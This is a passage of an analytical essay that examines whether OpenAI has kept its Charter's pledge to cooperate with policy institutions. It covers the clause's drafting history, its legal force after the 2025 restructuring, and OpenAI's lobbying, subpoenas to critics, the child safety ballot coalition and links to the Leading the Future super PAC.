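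This was much more demanding than attending meetings. OpenAI approached the institutions itself, gave them something the public didn't have, and took their findings into account in a pending decision. This is a useful standard for judging OpenAI's later conduct because it shows what the company could do under the clause when it chose to.

But all four partners were academic, though the Middlebury centre's work on terrorism was close to policy. OpenAI mainly asked governments to monitor how AI systems were spreading and improving, much as Clark had asked Congress. OpenAI kept the final decision on when to release GPT-2, and no public authority had a say in it. The case therefore does not support the deference reading.

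Some people doubted that OpenAI had acted out of caution. According to *OpenAI Under Fire*, critics accused it of overdramatising GPT-2 by withholding the code, and of becoming secretive by making employees sign non-disclosure agreements and keeping some projects quiet. The journalist Karen Hao, whose reporting TNW (2020) summarised, described an organisation "obsessed with maintaining secrecy" and protecting its image. These criticisms weaken the case for OpenAI as a model of openness. They are less relevant to the partnerships, since the outside teams did get access and OpenAI released the full model within nine months.

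### Who drafted the Charter and what they wanted

OpenAI does not say who wrote the Charter, and nobody who helped write it seems to have publicly explained what the cooperation clause meant. The best evidence of what OpenAI's leaders had in mind comes from private emails.

On 31 January 2018, about ten weeks before the Charter came out, Musk wrote that OpenAI was certain to fail against Google unless it changed course. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, another copy of the correspondence, gives Brockman's reply in full. He wrote that OpenAI's "biggest tool" was the moral high ground, and listed what it should do to keep it. Much of his list resembles the Charter. He thought that OpenAI's fiduciary duty should be to humanity, that it should refuse to destroy the world in a "down-to-the-wire race", and that researchers should see it as providing a public good. He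 also wanted OpenAI to "engage with government to provide trusted, unbiased policy advice".

If the cooperation clause grew out of that last item, it covers governments, and OpenAI had advice in mind. This is a fairly strict form of the engagement reading. Brockman said he often heard that government mistrusted recommendations from companies, and he wanted OpenAI's advice to be different. A company could be completely open about opposing a bill and still fall short of that if its advice was really meant to protect its revenue. The email is only supporting evidence, though, because Brockman didn't mention the Charter in it and he valued a good reputation partly because it was useful.

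Altman sent Musk a nearly finished draft of the Charter on 2 April, a few weeks after Musk left the board, and asked for his thoughts. Musk replied within the hour that it sounded fine. Before publication, OpenAI removed the word "creative" from its definition of AGI and changed "assiduously" to "diligently" in the sentence about conflicts of interest, but left the cooperation clause unchanged.

Brockman had also expected government to play a much larger role eventually. In a July 2017 email, he told Musk that OpenAI's path must go from a research nonprofit to a for-profit company and then to a "government project", and he put question marks for the date of the last step. OpenAI (2024) published the email during its legal dispute with Musk. If Brockman meant that the state would eventually take charge of AGI, the email is the best evidence from the period for the deference reading. But he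 didn't say who would be in control, and he may have meant only that the government would pay.

OpenAI was interested in government money. In April 2026 The New Yorker published an investigation of Altman by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, which the blogger Zvi quotes at length in *OpenAI #16*. They reported that in the summer of 2017 Altman told US intelligence officials that an "A.G.I. Manhattan Project" was under way in China and that OpenAI would need billions in public money to keep up. When the officials pressed him for evidence, he said he had "heard things". He later promised one of them evidence but never provided it. Altman says he doesn't recall describing China's efforts in exactly that way. If the report is right, he gave officials the opposite of trusted, unbiased advice, although OpenAI had not yet promised to cooperate with policy institutions.

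Farrow and Marantz also described a proposal known inside OpenAI as the "countries plan". According to Clark, Brockman wanted to create a prisoner's dilemma in which every nation had to fund OpenAI because it would be dangerous not to. Askell and colleagues wanted companies to escape this kind of trap, and the plan is hard to reconcile with the Charter's goal of a global community working together. Brockman says he wasn't serious. OpenAI dropped the plan after several employees talked about quitting over it.

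Amodei's views on the Charter are the best documented. He had commented on drafts of Altman's 2015 blog post, and Altman singled him out for thanks. He also kept more than 200 pages of notes while at OpenAI. Tech Brew, summarising the New Yorker investigation, reports that the notes show him arguing for the stop-and-assist clause, which he called "merge and assist". When OpenAI was negotiating an investment from Microsoft in 2019, he gave Altman a ranked list of safety demands, with keeping that clause at the top. Altman agreed. As the deal was closing, Amodei found a provision that would let Microsoft block OpenAI from merging with anyone. In the passages that Zvi quotes, Altman denied that the provision existed. Amodei read it aloud and eventually made another colleague confirm this to Altman directly. Altman says he doesn't remember this exchange.

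Amodei said that "eighty per cent of the charter was just betrayed". He now runs a competitor, and the figure was clearly not a careful calculation, but it suggests that one of the Charter's strongest advocates saw most of its value in the stop-and-assist clause. Amodei isn't on record fighting over the cooperation clause, and if nobody else did either, OpenAI had little reason to define it more precisely.

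## Was OpenAI ever formally bound by the clause?

For more than six years, OpenAI's for-profit company had a contractual duty to put the Charter's principles, including the one on cooperation, ahead of profit. That duty ended with the restructuring of October 2025. OpenAI still has agreements about the Charter with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, but the only thing the California agreement clearly requires is that the company publish the Charter.

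### The Charter as a public statement

In April 2018 OpenAI was a nonprofit with no for-profit arm. Its legal purpose came from its certificate of incorporation, the document that creates a corporation under state law. The Charter was a separate statement of how OpenAI meant to pursue that purpose. Clark told Congress that the Charter "governs" OpenAI's approach to its mission, but he was describing how the organisation ran itself, not a legally enforceable duty.

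The Charter could still matter in court as evidence. Not For Private Gain, a coalition of legal advocates, AI policy groups and former OpenAI employees, formed to oppose the later restructuring. In *An Open Letter*, the coalition argued that OpenAI should be held to the plain text of its articles of incorporation, and cited the Charter to support its reading of that text.

This approach gives some of the Charter's promises more weight than others. OpenAI's "fiduciary duty" to humanity has a close legal counterpart. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), the state's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of a Delaware nonprofit, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity". The cooperation clause has no such counterpart, so to act on it, an attorney general would have had to show that OpenAI was harming its mission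 by shutting out policy institutions.

### The operating agreement

OpenAI created its for-profit company, then called OpenAI LP, in March 2019 because it expected to need billions of dollars for computing power. In the announcement, OpenAI (2019) wrote that the company's "primary fiduciary obligation is to advance the aims of the OpenAI Charter". All investors and employees signed agreements that this obligation came first, even if it cost them their whole financial stake.

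The same priority appeared in the company's operating agreement, the contract that sets out the duties of the people who run it. Not For Private Gain (2025) quoted the provision in a letter to the two attorneys general: the company's duty to the mission and to "the principles advanced in the OpenAI, Inc. Charter" took precedence over "any obligation to generate a profit". Cooperation is one of those principles, so the agreement formally ranked the clause above profit.

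The agreement ranked the Charter above profit but did not settle what the Charter required. Suppose a safety bill would have cost OpenAI $200 million a year. If its managers had concluded that the Charter required them to support the bill, an investor could not have complained that they were sacrificing profit. If they had opposed the bill, they could not have justified that by its cost alone, but they could have argued that the clause required only honest engagement and that they had engaged honestly.

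Enforcement would have been indirect, through the attorneys general who supervise nonprofits. OpenAI's nonprofit wholly owned the entity that managed the for-profit company, so Not For Private Gain concluded that the attorneys general could enforce OpenAI's adherence to the Charter as well as to its mission. In OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), a letter to California's attorney general, the company's lawyers declined to debate how far his authority went and denied that OpenAI had misused any charitable assets. No attorney general appears to have tried to enforce the cooperation clause this way.

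The lawyers also quoted the precedence wording, but replaced the words about the Charter's principles with an ellipsis. They may only have wanted a shorter quotation, since they cited the Charter elsewhere in the letter for OpenAI's mission and its definition of AGI. But the omitted words had given the cooperation clause its precedence, and the plan they were defending would not have preserved them. The lawyers also described OpenAI's dealings with the two attorneys general as "productive cooperation" while OpenAI was trying to persuade both officials to let its plan go ahead. This use of the word fits the engagement reading, though lawyers writing to a regulator have good reason to be polite.

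OpenAI could also replace the operating agreement. In 2019 it warned that it "may update our implementation as the world changes", and it did so in 2025.

### The agreements with the attorneys general

In December 2024, OpenAI announced its original restructuring plan, which would have ended the nonprofit's control of the business. OpenAI did not mention the Charter in the plan. The attorneys general of Delaware and California both pressed for changes, and OpenAI agreed to keep the nonprofit in control of the new public benefit corporation. In October 2025, both attorneys general agreed not to object, subject to a long list of conditions.

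The California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) contains California's conditions. Its fourth paragraph commits the PBC to "publish" the OpenAI Charter, "which describes the principles the PBC will use to execute the Mission". Delaware set its conditions in a Statement of No Objection. Its Department of Justice summarised the statement in slightly stronger terms, writing that keeping the mission unchanged "will include the PBC using the principles" in the Charter.

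Not For Private Gain used a stronger verb than either, writing in its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) that the attorneys general had required the PBC to "adopt" the Charter as the principles by which it would carry out its mission. The group repeated this in a compliance review the following September (2026). But in the review's appendix, it listed the duty simply as publishing the Charter, and rated OpenAI compliant because the document was still on OpenAI's website.

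"Adopt" is stronger than California's text. The only act that paragraph plainly requires is publication, and another paragraph rules out any understanding between the parties beyond the written terms. But OpenAI probably promised more than publication. The sentence about the Charter is one of several "representations" that California's attorney general relied on when he agreed not to object, and OpenAI would have misled him if the PBC did not intend to use the Charter's principles. The Delaware summary also supports this reading, and Not For Private Gain quoted a lawyer in that state's office as calling the Charter "one of the key concessions that we got". So there is a reasonable argument that the PBC must use the principles, including the one on cooperation, but OpenAI could contest it.

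The Charter has much less protection than the mission. The mission is in the PBC's certificate of incorporation, and the PBC can't change the mission without the nonprofit's written approval. The nonprofit must give California's attorney general 21 days' notice before consenting. Neither rule mentions the OpenAI Charter. The memorandum does refer to changes in the "PBC Delaware charter", but that means the certificate of incorporation. If OpenAI deleted the cooperation clause, the attorney general would have to argue that the memorandum refers to the Charter as it stood in October 2025, rather than whatever OpenAI later posts at the same address. He would have a good case, since a promise to publish a document means little if one party can rewrite it.

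The restructuring had a larger effect on how OpenAI may weigh profit when it lobbies. The PBC's directors must consider only the mission when they decide safety and security issues. On other matters, Delaware law tells them to balance the mission against the interests of shareholders and of other people the company affects. Not For Private Gain called it regrettable that the mission-only rule does not explicitly extend to lobbying. In the example of the $200 million bill, the directors could now count the $200 million as a legitimate reason to oppose the bill.

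If lobbying on a safety law counts as a safety and security issue, the directors might have to put the mission first when deciding on it. California's wording could be read that way, because it covers issues "related to the OpenAI enterprise" and includes the work of the nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee without limiting the term to that work. Not For Private Gain says OpenAI has not publicly explained how it interprets the phrase. Even under that reading, putting the mission first is not quite the same as putting the Charter first.

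OpenAI lobbied under a contract that ranked the Charter's principles above profit from late 2023, when it first lobbied Congress, until October 2025. No such contract has constrained its lobbying in 2026.

### Who could enforce it, and how

The parties to the California memorandum are the state's attorney general and the nonprofit. The PBC didn't sign it, although the nonprofit made promises on its behalf. Disputes go to the Superior Court in San Francisco, and the agreement ends only if both parties consent in writing. According to *The End of OpenAI's Nonprofit Era*, an article first published in the Substack newsletter Obsolete, the attorneys general of California and Delaware both made their non-objection depend on OpenAI meeting the conditions and reserved the right to go to court.

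Neither agreement gives a think tank or a legislator a right to sue. California can let a private person, called a "relator", bring a case in the attorney general's place, but it refused Elon Musk's application to do so. Shareholders are an unlikely substitute. Only significant shareholders can enforce a Delaware PBC's public benefit purpose, and according to Not For Private Gain, there was no known reported case of any doing so. OpenAI's shareholders would also be suing over the mission, which is the purpose in the certificate, and few shareholders would object to lobbying that protected profits.

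Even an attorney general would have trouble enforcing the clause because its wording is vague. A judge could easily determine whether the Charter is on OpenAI's website, but to decide whether the PBC "uses" the principle of cooperation, the judge would first have to decide what "actively cooperate" requires. A memo telling staff to ignore the Charter or to refuse all contact with policy institutes might prove a breach, as might proof that OpenAI had deceived a legislative committee. But a court would be very unlikely to find a duty to support particular bills, and an order to stop lobbying would probably conflict with the constitutional right to petition the government.

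OpenAI's current mission statement doesn't mention safety, a much more central promise than cooperation, and a critic named Ebrahim told Fortune (2026) that this omission would make it hard to hold the two boards accountable for safety. The statement doesn't mention cooperation either, and the agreements have no special rule for it, as they do for safety.

An attorney general could do more with the clause outside court. Under the memorandum, senior PBC staff must be available to meet California's attorney general every quarter, and members of a nonprofit board committee must be available twice a year. The PBC must also publish a report on its progress towards the mission at least once a year. The attorney general could use the meetings to ask how OpenAI reconciles a lobbying campaign with the Charter, without first proving a breach.

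### What Musk v. Altman decided

The only major trial about OpenAI's founding promises did not settle whether the Charter binds the company. Musk sued Altman and OpenAI in 2024, arguing that OpenAI had betrayed its original mission when it added a for-profit arm. No claim for breach of the Charter reached the jury, which considered claims of breach of a charitable trust and unjust enrichment, and a claim that Microsoft had aided the breach of trust, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*.

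After three weeks of testimony, the nine jurors took about two hours to find unanimously that Musk had sued too late. Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026) reports that the time limit for suing was three years and that the jury did not rule on the merits. The verdict, on 18 May 2026, was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it and dismissed the case. She said "a substantial amount of evidence" supported the jury's finding, according to Michigan Public (2026). PBS's *Jury throws out Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman* reports that Musk called the verdict a "terrible precedent" and vowed to appeal.

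OpenAI can't fairly cite this result as proof that its early commitments had no legal force, because the jury never reached that question. A win for Musk wouldn't have clarified much about the cooperation clause either. His case depended on whether his donations had created a charitable trust, and he argued mostly about money and corporate form. A court could have found such a trust without deciding whether OpenAI owed anything to policy institutions.

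### Altman's principles of April 2026

Three weeks before that verdict, Altman published the five principles that OpenAI now cites in its policy agenda: democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. They probably did not replace the Charter, though some press reports treated them as a replacement. Altman did not mention the Charter or withdraw anything in it. OpenAI also had no right to withdraw the Charter on its own, because its agreement to publish it ends only with California's consent. Not For Private Gain found the Charter still on the site in September.

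Altman describes whom OpenAI will work with more clearly than the clause does. Under "resilience", he promised that OpenAI would work with "other companies, ecosystems, governments, and society" on the new risks AI creates, a list that can't be read as covering only think tanks. Research and policy institutes, which the Charter put first, are no longer named and have to be counted as part of "society".

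Altman also gave cooperation a more definite purpose. He expected periods of collaboration meant to ensure that "we have sufficiently solved serious alignment, safety, or societal problems" before OpenAI went further. ("Alignment" means making an AI system's goals match what people intend.) Unlike the cooperation clause, his statement implies that OpenAI might hold back its own work until the problems were solved. But he didn't say who would decide when a problem was solved, and his "we" leaves OpenAI at least a share in the decision.

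Altman's commitment is weaker than the Charter's, though. The Charter's "We will actively cooperate" applies at all times. Altman's sentence about holding back is a forecast ("We expect there will be periods"), so OpenAI could say in any given year that such a period had not begun.

His line about settling key decisions democratically comes closest to the deference reading, but it fits the weak version of deference much better than the strong one. He wrote that these decisions should be "not just made by AI labs", which still gives the labs a role. A company can also argue its case to a legislature and still let the legislature decide.

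Altman widened the old pledge to name governments and to cover pauses in OpenAI's work, but he stated the new parts less firmly. They can't show what OpenAI meant in 2018, and are better understood as an additional promise that Altman expected to revise. He wrote that OpenAI must be ready to update its positions and would be transparent about "when, how, and why our operating principles change".

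### The commitments that survive

A commitment can be legal, institutional or moral. A court can enforce a legal commitment, and the only ones here are the duty to publish the Charter and the arguable duty to use its principles. A company builds an institutional commitment into its own decisions by making somebody responsible for it. A moral commitment requires only a promise that people were entitled to take seriously.

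The institutional commitment is weak. For model releases, OpenAI has a Safety and Security Committee, whose chair, Zico Kolter, testified in Musk v. Altman that it had twice formally asked for a delay. No comparable body is publicly known to check OpenAI's lobbying against the Charter. Bret Taylor, who chairs the boards of both the nonprofit and the PBC, told the court that the nonprofit was a "grantmaking organization", and *Not For Private Gain* found no public evidence that it had any staff dedicated to overseeing the PBC. OpenAI's *Our structure* says the PBC must advance its "stated mission" but doesn't mention the Charter. Staff who write OpenAI's policy positions can work from Altman's five principles and may rarely look at the Charter.

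OpenAI's moral commitment remains fully in place. It has never retracted the clause, and it still introduces the Charter as "the principles we use". OpenAI might once have argued that the nonprofit made the promise in 2018 and that the for-profit company that does the lobbying had promised nothing. The restructuring removed that excuse, because the PBC has published the Charter as a description of its own principles since October 2025.

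OpenAI's staff may have the strongest claim to have relied on the Charter. Those who joined under the 2019 structure signed documents that put the Charter ahead of their pay-outs. In a proposed brief in Musk's lawsuit, former employees described the nonprofit's control of the business as "critical to OpenAI's ability to attract and retain talent". Employees who joined because of such assurances would have a better claim than most outsiders, even on Thomson's stricter view of promises.

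## If the clause promised only engagement, did OpenAI keep it?

On the engagement reading, OpenAI can oppose a safety bill and still keep its promise, provided it does so honestly. A good argument for allowing this is that legislators writing rules for a new technology need to know where a draft would fail, and the companies building the technology are often the first to see it. A committee can check, publish and answer a signed letter of opposition. If the clause ruled out such letters, OpenAI could only praise bills or keep quiet, and legislators would learn less.

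The same argument limits what counts as honest opposition. A company's objections are useful to a policy institution only if the institution knows who is behind them and can trust the facts in them. Other people must also be able to disagree without fearing retaliation from the company. OpenAI's ordinary lobbying mostly meets these conditions, but some of its dealings with critics and allies in 2025 and 2026 do not.

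### Ordinary engagement and its cost

OpenAI has done a lot of what the clause describes. Altman testified to the US Senate in 2023, and the company publishes its positions, which lets outsiders compare them with its lobbying. In its June 2026 policy agenda, OpenAI named the California, New York and Illinois safety laws that it wanted other states to align with. It also writes to officials under its own name. In a letter to California's governor, Gavin Newsom, about SB 1119, a youth safety bill, OpenAI devoted a paragraph to the quizzes and study tools in ChatGPT for Teens. That paragraph is closer to marketing than to policy advice, but Newsom could see that it came from OpenAI.

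Some of this work goes beyond lobbying. OpenAI's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, a report to a voluntary international scheme, describes how the company tests its models for biological, chemical and cybersecurity risks. OpenAI also has testing agreements with the US and UK institutes and has signed the EU's code of practice. In September 2026, OpenAI hired three more people to work on state policy, according to Axios' *OpenAI expands policy team amid legislative headwinds* (2026). One of them, Jessica Schumer, had been chief of staff at President Obama's Council of Economic Advisers.

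All this easily satisfies the word "actively". It is weaker evidence of good faith, because a company can hold many meetings and mislead people in all of them.

OpenAI's spending on federal lobbying has the same limitation. News organisations and watchdogs compiled the figures below from federal disclosures.

| Period | OpenAI's federal lobbying |
|---|---|
| 2023 | $260,000 |
| 2024 | $800,000 in the first half, under $2.8 million for the year |
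| 2025 | Under $4 million |
| January to March 2026 | $1 million |
| April to June 2026 | About $1.2 million |
| July to September 2026 | Part of a combined $7.5 million for OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia |

The upper limits for 2024 and 2025 are inferred from an Axios report that OpenAI spent more on lobbying in the first quarter of 2026 than in any earlier quarter, so no earlier quarter can have cost more than $1 million. The upper limit for 2025 is only about 3% of the $130 million that Bloomberg Law's *The Web of Tech Power Fighting to Shape the Future of AI* (2026) gives as the total for AI lobbying that year.

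On the engagement reading, these sums alone prove nothing. They mostly pay for people to talk to legislators and officials, which is engagement. A company has to list the issues it lobbied on and the parts of government it contacted in a form like OpenAI's *Lobbying Report*, but nobody checks whether its lobbyists told the truth. The forms also leave out state campaigns. In 2026, OpenAI pledged $10 million to a single campaign in California, more than it can have spent on federal lobbying from 2023 to mid-2026.

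### The subpoenas to critics

In August 2025, while California was debating the AI safety bill SB 53, OpenAI sent subpoenas (legal demands for documents or testimony) to at least two small nonprofits that had criticised it. The subpoenas were part of OpenAI's defence against Elon Musk's lawsuit over its restructuring.

One of the nonprofits was Encode, an AI policy group with three full-time employees. It had worked on SB 53, criticised the restructuring and filed a brief supporting some of Musk's arguments in the lawsuit. OpenAI subpoenaed both Encode and its general counsel, Nathan Calvin. Goldman (2025), in *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California's AI safety law*, reports that a sheriff's deputy delivered Calvin's subpoena as he and his wife were sitting down to dinner. According to Calvin, OpenAI demanded all his private communications about SB 53.

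The other was the Midas Project, a watchdog that had published a 50-page report on OpenAI's history. Its founder, Tyler Johnston, was its only employee (Field, 2025, *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI*). OpenAI subpoenaed Johnston and his organisation for every document relating to OpenAI's governance and investors in the "broadest sense permitted". Johnston said this amounted to a request for a list of every journalist, congressional office, former employee and partner organisation they had spoken to about the restructuring.

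OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, said the company wanted to know whether Encode was working with anyone who had a competing commercial interest. He said Encode's support for Musk in the lawsuit, and funding it had not fully disclosed, raised "legitimate questions". He called subpoenas a standard part of litigation. The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas* reports that he also called delivery by a sheriff normal, and said OpenAI had not opposed SB 53 but had only commented on how to harmonise it with other standards.

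Calvin replied that Musk did not fund Encode and that OpenAI was using the lawsuit as a pretext to intimidate its critics. Encode formally refused to hand over any documents, and Calvin said in October that OpenAI had not responded. Johnston said he would gladly have answered a simple question about Musk's money with "man I wish".

No court appears to have ruled on whether these subpoenas were proper. A magistrate judge did limit OpenAI's evidence-gathering that August, but on a different matter, blocking further inquiries into Musk's $97.4 billion offer for OpenAI and any part Meta had played in it (Koenig, 2025, *OpenAI Denied Discovery On Musk's Buy Offer, Meta's Role*).

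Encode and the Midas Project both work on AI policy, so Encode at least is a policy institution even if the clause covers only think tanks and similar bodies. The remaining question is whether OpenAI obstructed them. Kwon's defence is reasonable, though limited. Musk was a rich competitor who was suing OpenAI, and Encode had chosen to take part in the case. A company doesn't give up its right to defend itself in court by promising to cooperate with policy institutions.

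But OpenAI asked for much more than this defence can justify. To find out whether Musk was funding its critics, it could have requested records of payments from him and his companies. If it suspected that he was also directing their work, it could have asked for their messages to him and his staff. Calvin's other communications about SB 53 had no obvious connection to the lawsuit. Demanding them could also do harm whatever the motive, because a legislator's aide will be less frank with a nonprofit if OpenAI's lawyers may read the emails. And a group with one or three employees can't easily spare the time to fight a company then worth about half a trillion dollars.

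OpenAI's critics don't agree on its motive. Calvin alleged a deliberate pretext, while the blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI #15*, called the episode "paranoid lawfare", which implies that OpenAI sincerely suspected Musk was involved everywhere. Sincere suspicion would make the subpoenas less cynical, but the demand about SB 53 would still have hindered people working on a bill. That demand probably broke the promise, unless OpenAI had a reason it hasn't made public.

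Some people who knew the company well had similar doubts. Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, could have lost his job for criticising the company, but he wrote in a personal capacity that "this doesn't seem great" and that there were many ways to "engage productively" on a bill like SB 53. He warned against becoming "a frightening power instead of a virtuous one". Helen Toner, a former board member who had tried to remove Altman in 2023 and had fallen out with the company's leadership, criticised "dishonesty & intimidation tactics" in OpenAI's policy work.

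The subpoenas did not permanently end contact between the two sides. By May 2026 Calvin was "pleasantly surprised" by OpenAI's support for an Illinois safety bill, according to Politico's *Inside the next phase of OpenAI's political strategy*. OpenAI can fairly cite that support as evidence that its conduct has improved since the subpoenas, but it doesn't change how broad the earlier demand was.

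### The child safety coalition

In California, OpenAI pledged $10 million to a campaign on children's use of chatbots. In October 2025 Newsom vetoed a bill on the subject co-sponsored by Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group. KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner on New Kids AI Safety Ballot* notes that OpenAI's lobbyists had opposed the bill. The group's founder then filed a ballot initiative, a proposed law that the public votes on directly, and OpenAI filed a competing one.

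In January 2026 the two sides combined their proposals in the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act. The measure would have made companies use age checks, banned advertising aimed at children and required independent safety audits every year. Lawyers working for OpenAI set up a committee, the Parents & Kids Safe AI Coalition, to promote it. As of April, OpenAI was the committee's only funder.

Several child safety groups that the coalition approached said they had not known this, as the San Francisco Standard first reported. According to a blog summary of the newspaper's findings by Mysterium VPN, a software vendor, emails to these groups in February described the measure as "sponsored by Common Sense" and did not name OpenAI. The coalition's homepage and list of members did not name it either. In March the coalition asked some of the same groups to endorse a list of policy priorities, and again some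 did not realise how involved OpenAI was. At least two withdrew when they found out. One nonprofit leader, whom Gizmodo's *Group pushing age verification requirements for AI* quotes from the Standard, stopped short of calling the organisers liars but said "they're sending emails that are pretty misleading".

OpenAI did not reply to Gizmodo's request for comment before publication, and it doesn't seem to have publicly explained the omission since.

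OpenAI has a partial defence, because the public record shows that it did not hide its support for the measure from California as a whole. Common Sense Media (2026) announced the measure jointly with OpenAI on 9 January, weeks before the first emails. It also wrote the merged text, so "sponsored by Common Sense" was true, though incomplete. Markkula Center for Applied Ethics' *OpenAI Joins Coalition to Help Keep Kids Safe When Using Artificial Intelligence* cites an NBC Bay Area report that OpenAI was joining the coalition. Opponents also knew of OpenAI's role. In March, EPIC (2026), a privacy group, joined others in a letter asking OpenAI to withdraw the initiative, which they thought too narrow and likely to limit families' right to sue.

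A group that endorses a campaign should not have to search the news to learn who is paying for it, though. Campaigns collect endorsements to show legislators that independent organisations agree, and an endorsement is weaker evidence of agreement if the endorser has been misinformed. OpenAI's role was also relevant to the decision to endorse, because families were suing the company over teenagers' suicides and its lobbyists had opposed the earlier bill. Gizmodo added that age checks might benefit Altman personally, since he also headed a company that sells them. The withdrawals show that at least two groups would have decided differently if the coalition had told them about OpenAI's role at the start.

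Futurism's *Open Secrets* called the coalition a front group, which is a little too strong given the joint announcement. But OpenAI fails the engagement test more clearly here than with the subpoenas, because no lawsuit gave it a competing reason to act as it did and one sentence in an email would have solved the problem. The second round of emails also makes an innocent oversight harder to believe. It isn't known whether anyone at OpenAI approved the wording.

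On the engagement reading, OpenAI's record is better in the policy dispute itself. After Common Sense Media met the measure's critics in February, the sponsors put the initiative on hold and began negotiating with the legislature. Negotiation gave legislators and opponents a chance to change the text, while a ballot would have given them only a yes-or-no vote.

### Leading the Future

Leading the Future is the largest political group the AI industry has created, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was one of its main donors. It is a super PAC, a committee that may raise unlimited sums to support or oppose candidates but may not give them money or coordinate its spending with them. A ballot committee, such as the one OpenAI set up in California, campaigns for or against a proposed law. It can also raise unlimited sums, but it has no candidate it must stay independent of, so a company may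 write the measure, pay for the campaign and run the committee itself.

Leading the Future launched in August 2025 to promote light regulation and a single national set of AI rules that would override state laws. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz each gave it $25 million, according to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). The group said that Brockman and his wife, Anna, would give $50 million, half in 2025 and half in 2026. They paid the first $25 million, which was more than twice the most that OpenAI could have spent on federal lobbying up to the middle of 2026.

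The group's best-known target was Alex Bores, a congressional candidate and New York legislator who co-wrote the state's AI safety law, the RAISE Act. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him in the June 2026 Democratic primary. Public First, a rival network with significant backing from Anthropic, spent about $15 million to support him. Bores came second to Micah Lasher, who was not an obvious ally for Leading the Future because he had also campaigned on AI safety.

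Leading the Future had done better in March, when Axios' *OpenAI has good opening night in 2026 primary season* (2026) reported that all three House candidates it backed in that night's Republican primaries had won. It did badly in the November general election. Its affiliates spent $4.8 million on the Republican Darline Graham in South Carolina's Senate race, the most they spent on any competitive seat, and she lost to Annie Andrews, who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline". Most of the group's other general election spending went to safe seats. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) found the same pattern across the cryptocurrency and AI industries, whose super PACs won safe races but spent most of their money in competitive races on losing candidates.

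White told NPR, in Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026), that one junior member of Congress would have little effect on AI law, and that a major purpose of the spending was to send a message to other candidates who might favour stricter rules. If OpenAI had run this campaign itself, defenders of the engagement reading would disagree about whether it kept the pledge. Campaigning openly against a legislator is a normal part of democracy, and voters can ignore the advertisements, but spending $8 million to make an example of someone who wrote a safety law is hard to describe as cooperating with his legislature.

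Some of the network's other tactics would plainly breach the pledge. In June 2026 the Midas Project linked fake social media accounts to Build American AI, a nonprofit offshoot of Leading the Future. One of them posed as an opponent of AI and posted memes that encouraged violence. Build American AI said the accounts were not a "core part" of its strategy. A company that impersonated its own critics would be deceiving policy-makers about what those critics believe. A month earlier, the Campaign Legal Center had alleged in a complaint to the Federal Election Commission that the network's super PACs were hiding payments behind shell companies. Whether OpenAI kept a promise of engagement therefore depends heavily on whether it is responsible for what Leading the Future does.

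### OpenAI's statement of June 2026

OpenAI addressed that question in a statement on political advocacy on 1 June 2026. It wrote that it had made no donations to super PACs, candidates or campaigns and had no employee-funded PAC. It said the Brockmans had supported Leading the Future in a personal capacity, and that the company did not direct the group or have "visibility into their operations". "No outside political group speaks for OpenAI," it added. It promised to be transparent if its approach to donations changed.

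In February, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, had already told staff in a memo that the company would not give to political action committees or to 501(c)(4) groups, nonprofits that can campaign without naming their donors. He told CNN the reason was that the company wanted to keep control of its political spending (Gold, *Why OpenAI says it isn't spending on Super PACs*).

Nothing in the public record contradicts the claim that OpenAI gave Leading the Future no money, but Lehane's reported ties to the group raise a different problem. Before joining OpenAI, he had helped launch Fairshake, the cryptocurrency super PAC that Leading the Future was modelled on. One of Leading the Future's two leaders had been Fairshake's spokesman. The Wall Street Journal reported that Lehane discussed Leading the Future before its launch with the head of government affairs at the investment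 firm Andreessen Horowitz. Wired reported that he had also advised Brockman on his political donations, which Brockman described as serving OpenAI's mission.

Lehane has called the super PAC "an independent thing that runs on its own". In *The Shell Game*, a hostile commentary that quotes this remark, Maio argues that Lehane helped design the group and that OpenAI's claim to be separate from it is "technically true and structurally ridiculous". It is fair to call the claim technically true. OpenAI said in June that it does not direct the group, while the reports about Lehane mostly concern how the group began. Someone can help start an organisation without running it afterwards.

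But OpenAI left Lehane's role out of a statement meant to clear up "questions around Leading the Future". A legislator who read it would learn that Brockman was a donor but not that OpenAI's chief lobbyist had reportedly discussed the project before it existed. If the clause requires candour, this omission is a failing, though a smaller one than the coalition's emails because newspapers had already reported the connection.

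The statement also sits awkwardly with the coalition. OpenAI wrote that many technology companies had started employee-funded PACs or funded existing ones "to shape the public narrative around AI", and that it had not. This is literally true, because the coalition's money came from the company and OpenAI's lawyers created the committee instead of joining an existing one. But most readers would conclude that OpenAI had stayed out of political committees altogether, when its lawyers had set one up five months earlier. OpenAI also wrote that advocacy groups should be "honest about whom they represent" and avoid astroturfing, the practice of disguising a paid campaign as a grassroots one. Its own coalition had fallen short of that standard in February and March.

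After June, OpenAI and Brockman moved further away from the super PAC. Ten days after the statement, Brockman told staff on Slack that he felt "terrible" about how the group kept reflecting on OpenAI and had no plans to give more. This became public only when The New York Times obtained the message, according to Stan (2026), in *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*. Employees had criticised the donation as an attempt by OpenAI's leaders to block regulation, and Lovely (2026), in *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down*, credits them with the reversal. If that is right, OpenAI's staff did more to separate the company from Leading the Future than any of its formal safeguards did.

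### Whose acts count as OpenAI's

The law generally holds employers responsible for what their staff do as part of their jobs, but not for what they do in their own time. A similar rule works for the Charter. An act counts as OpenAI's if the company paid for or controlled it, or if someone did it as part of their job there. A personal donation, even from a senior executive, doesn't count unless OpenAI requested or reimbursed it.

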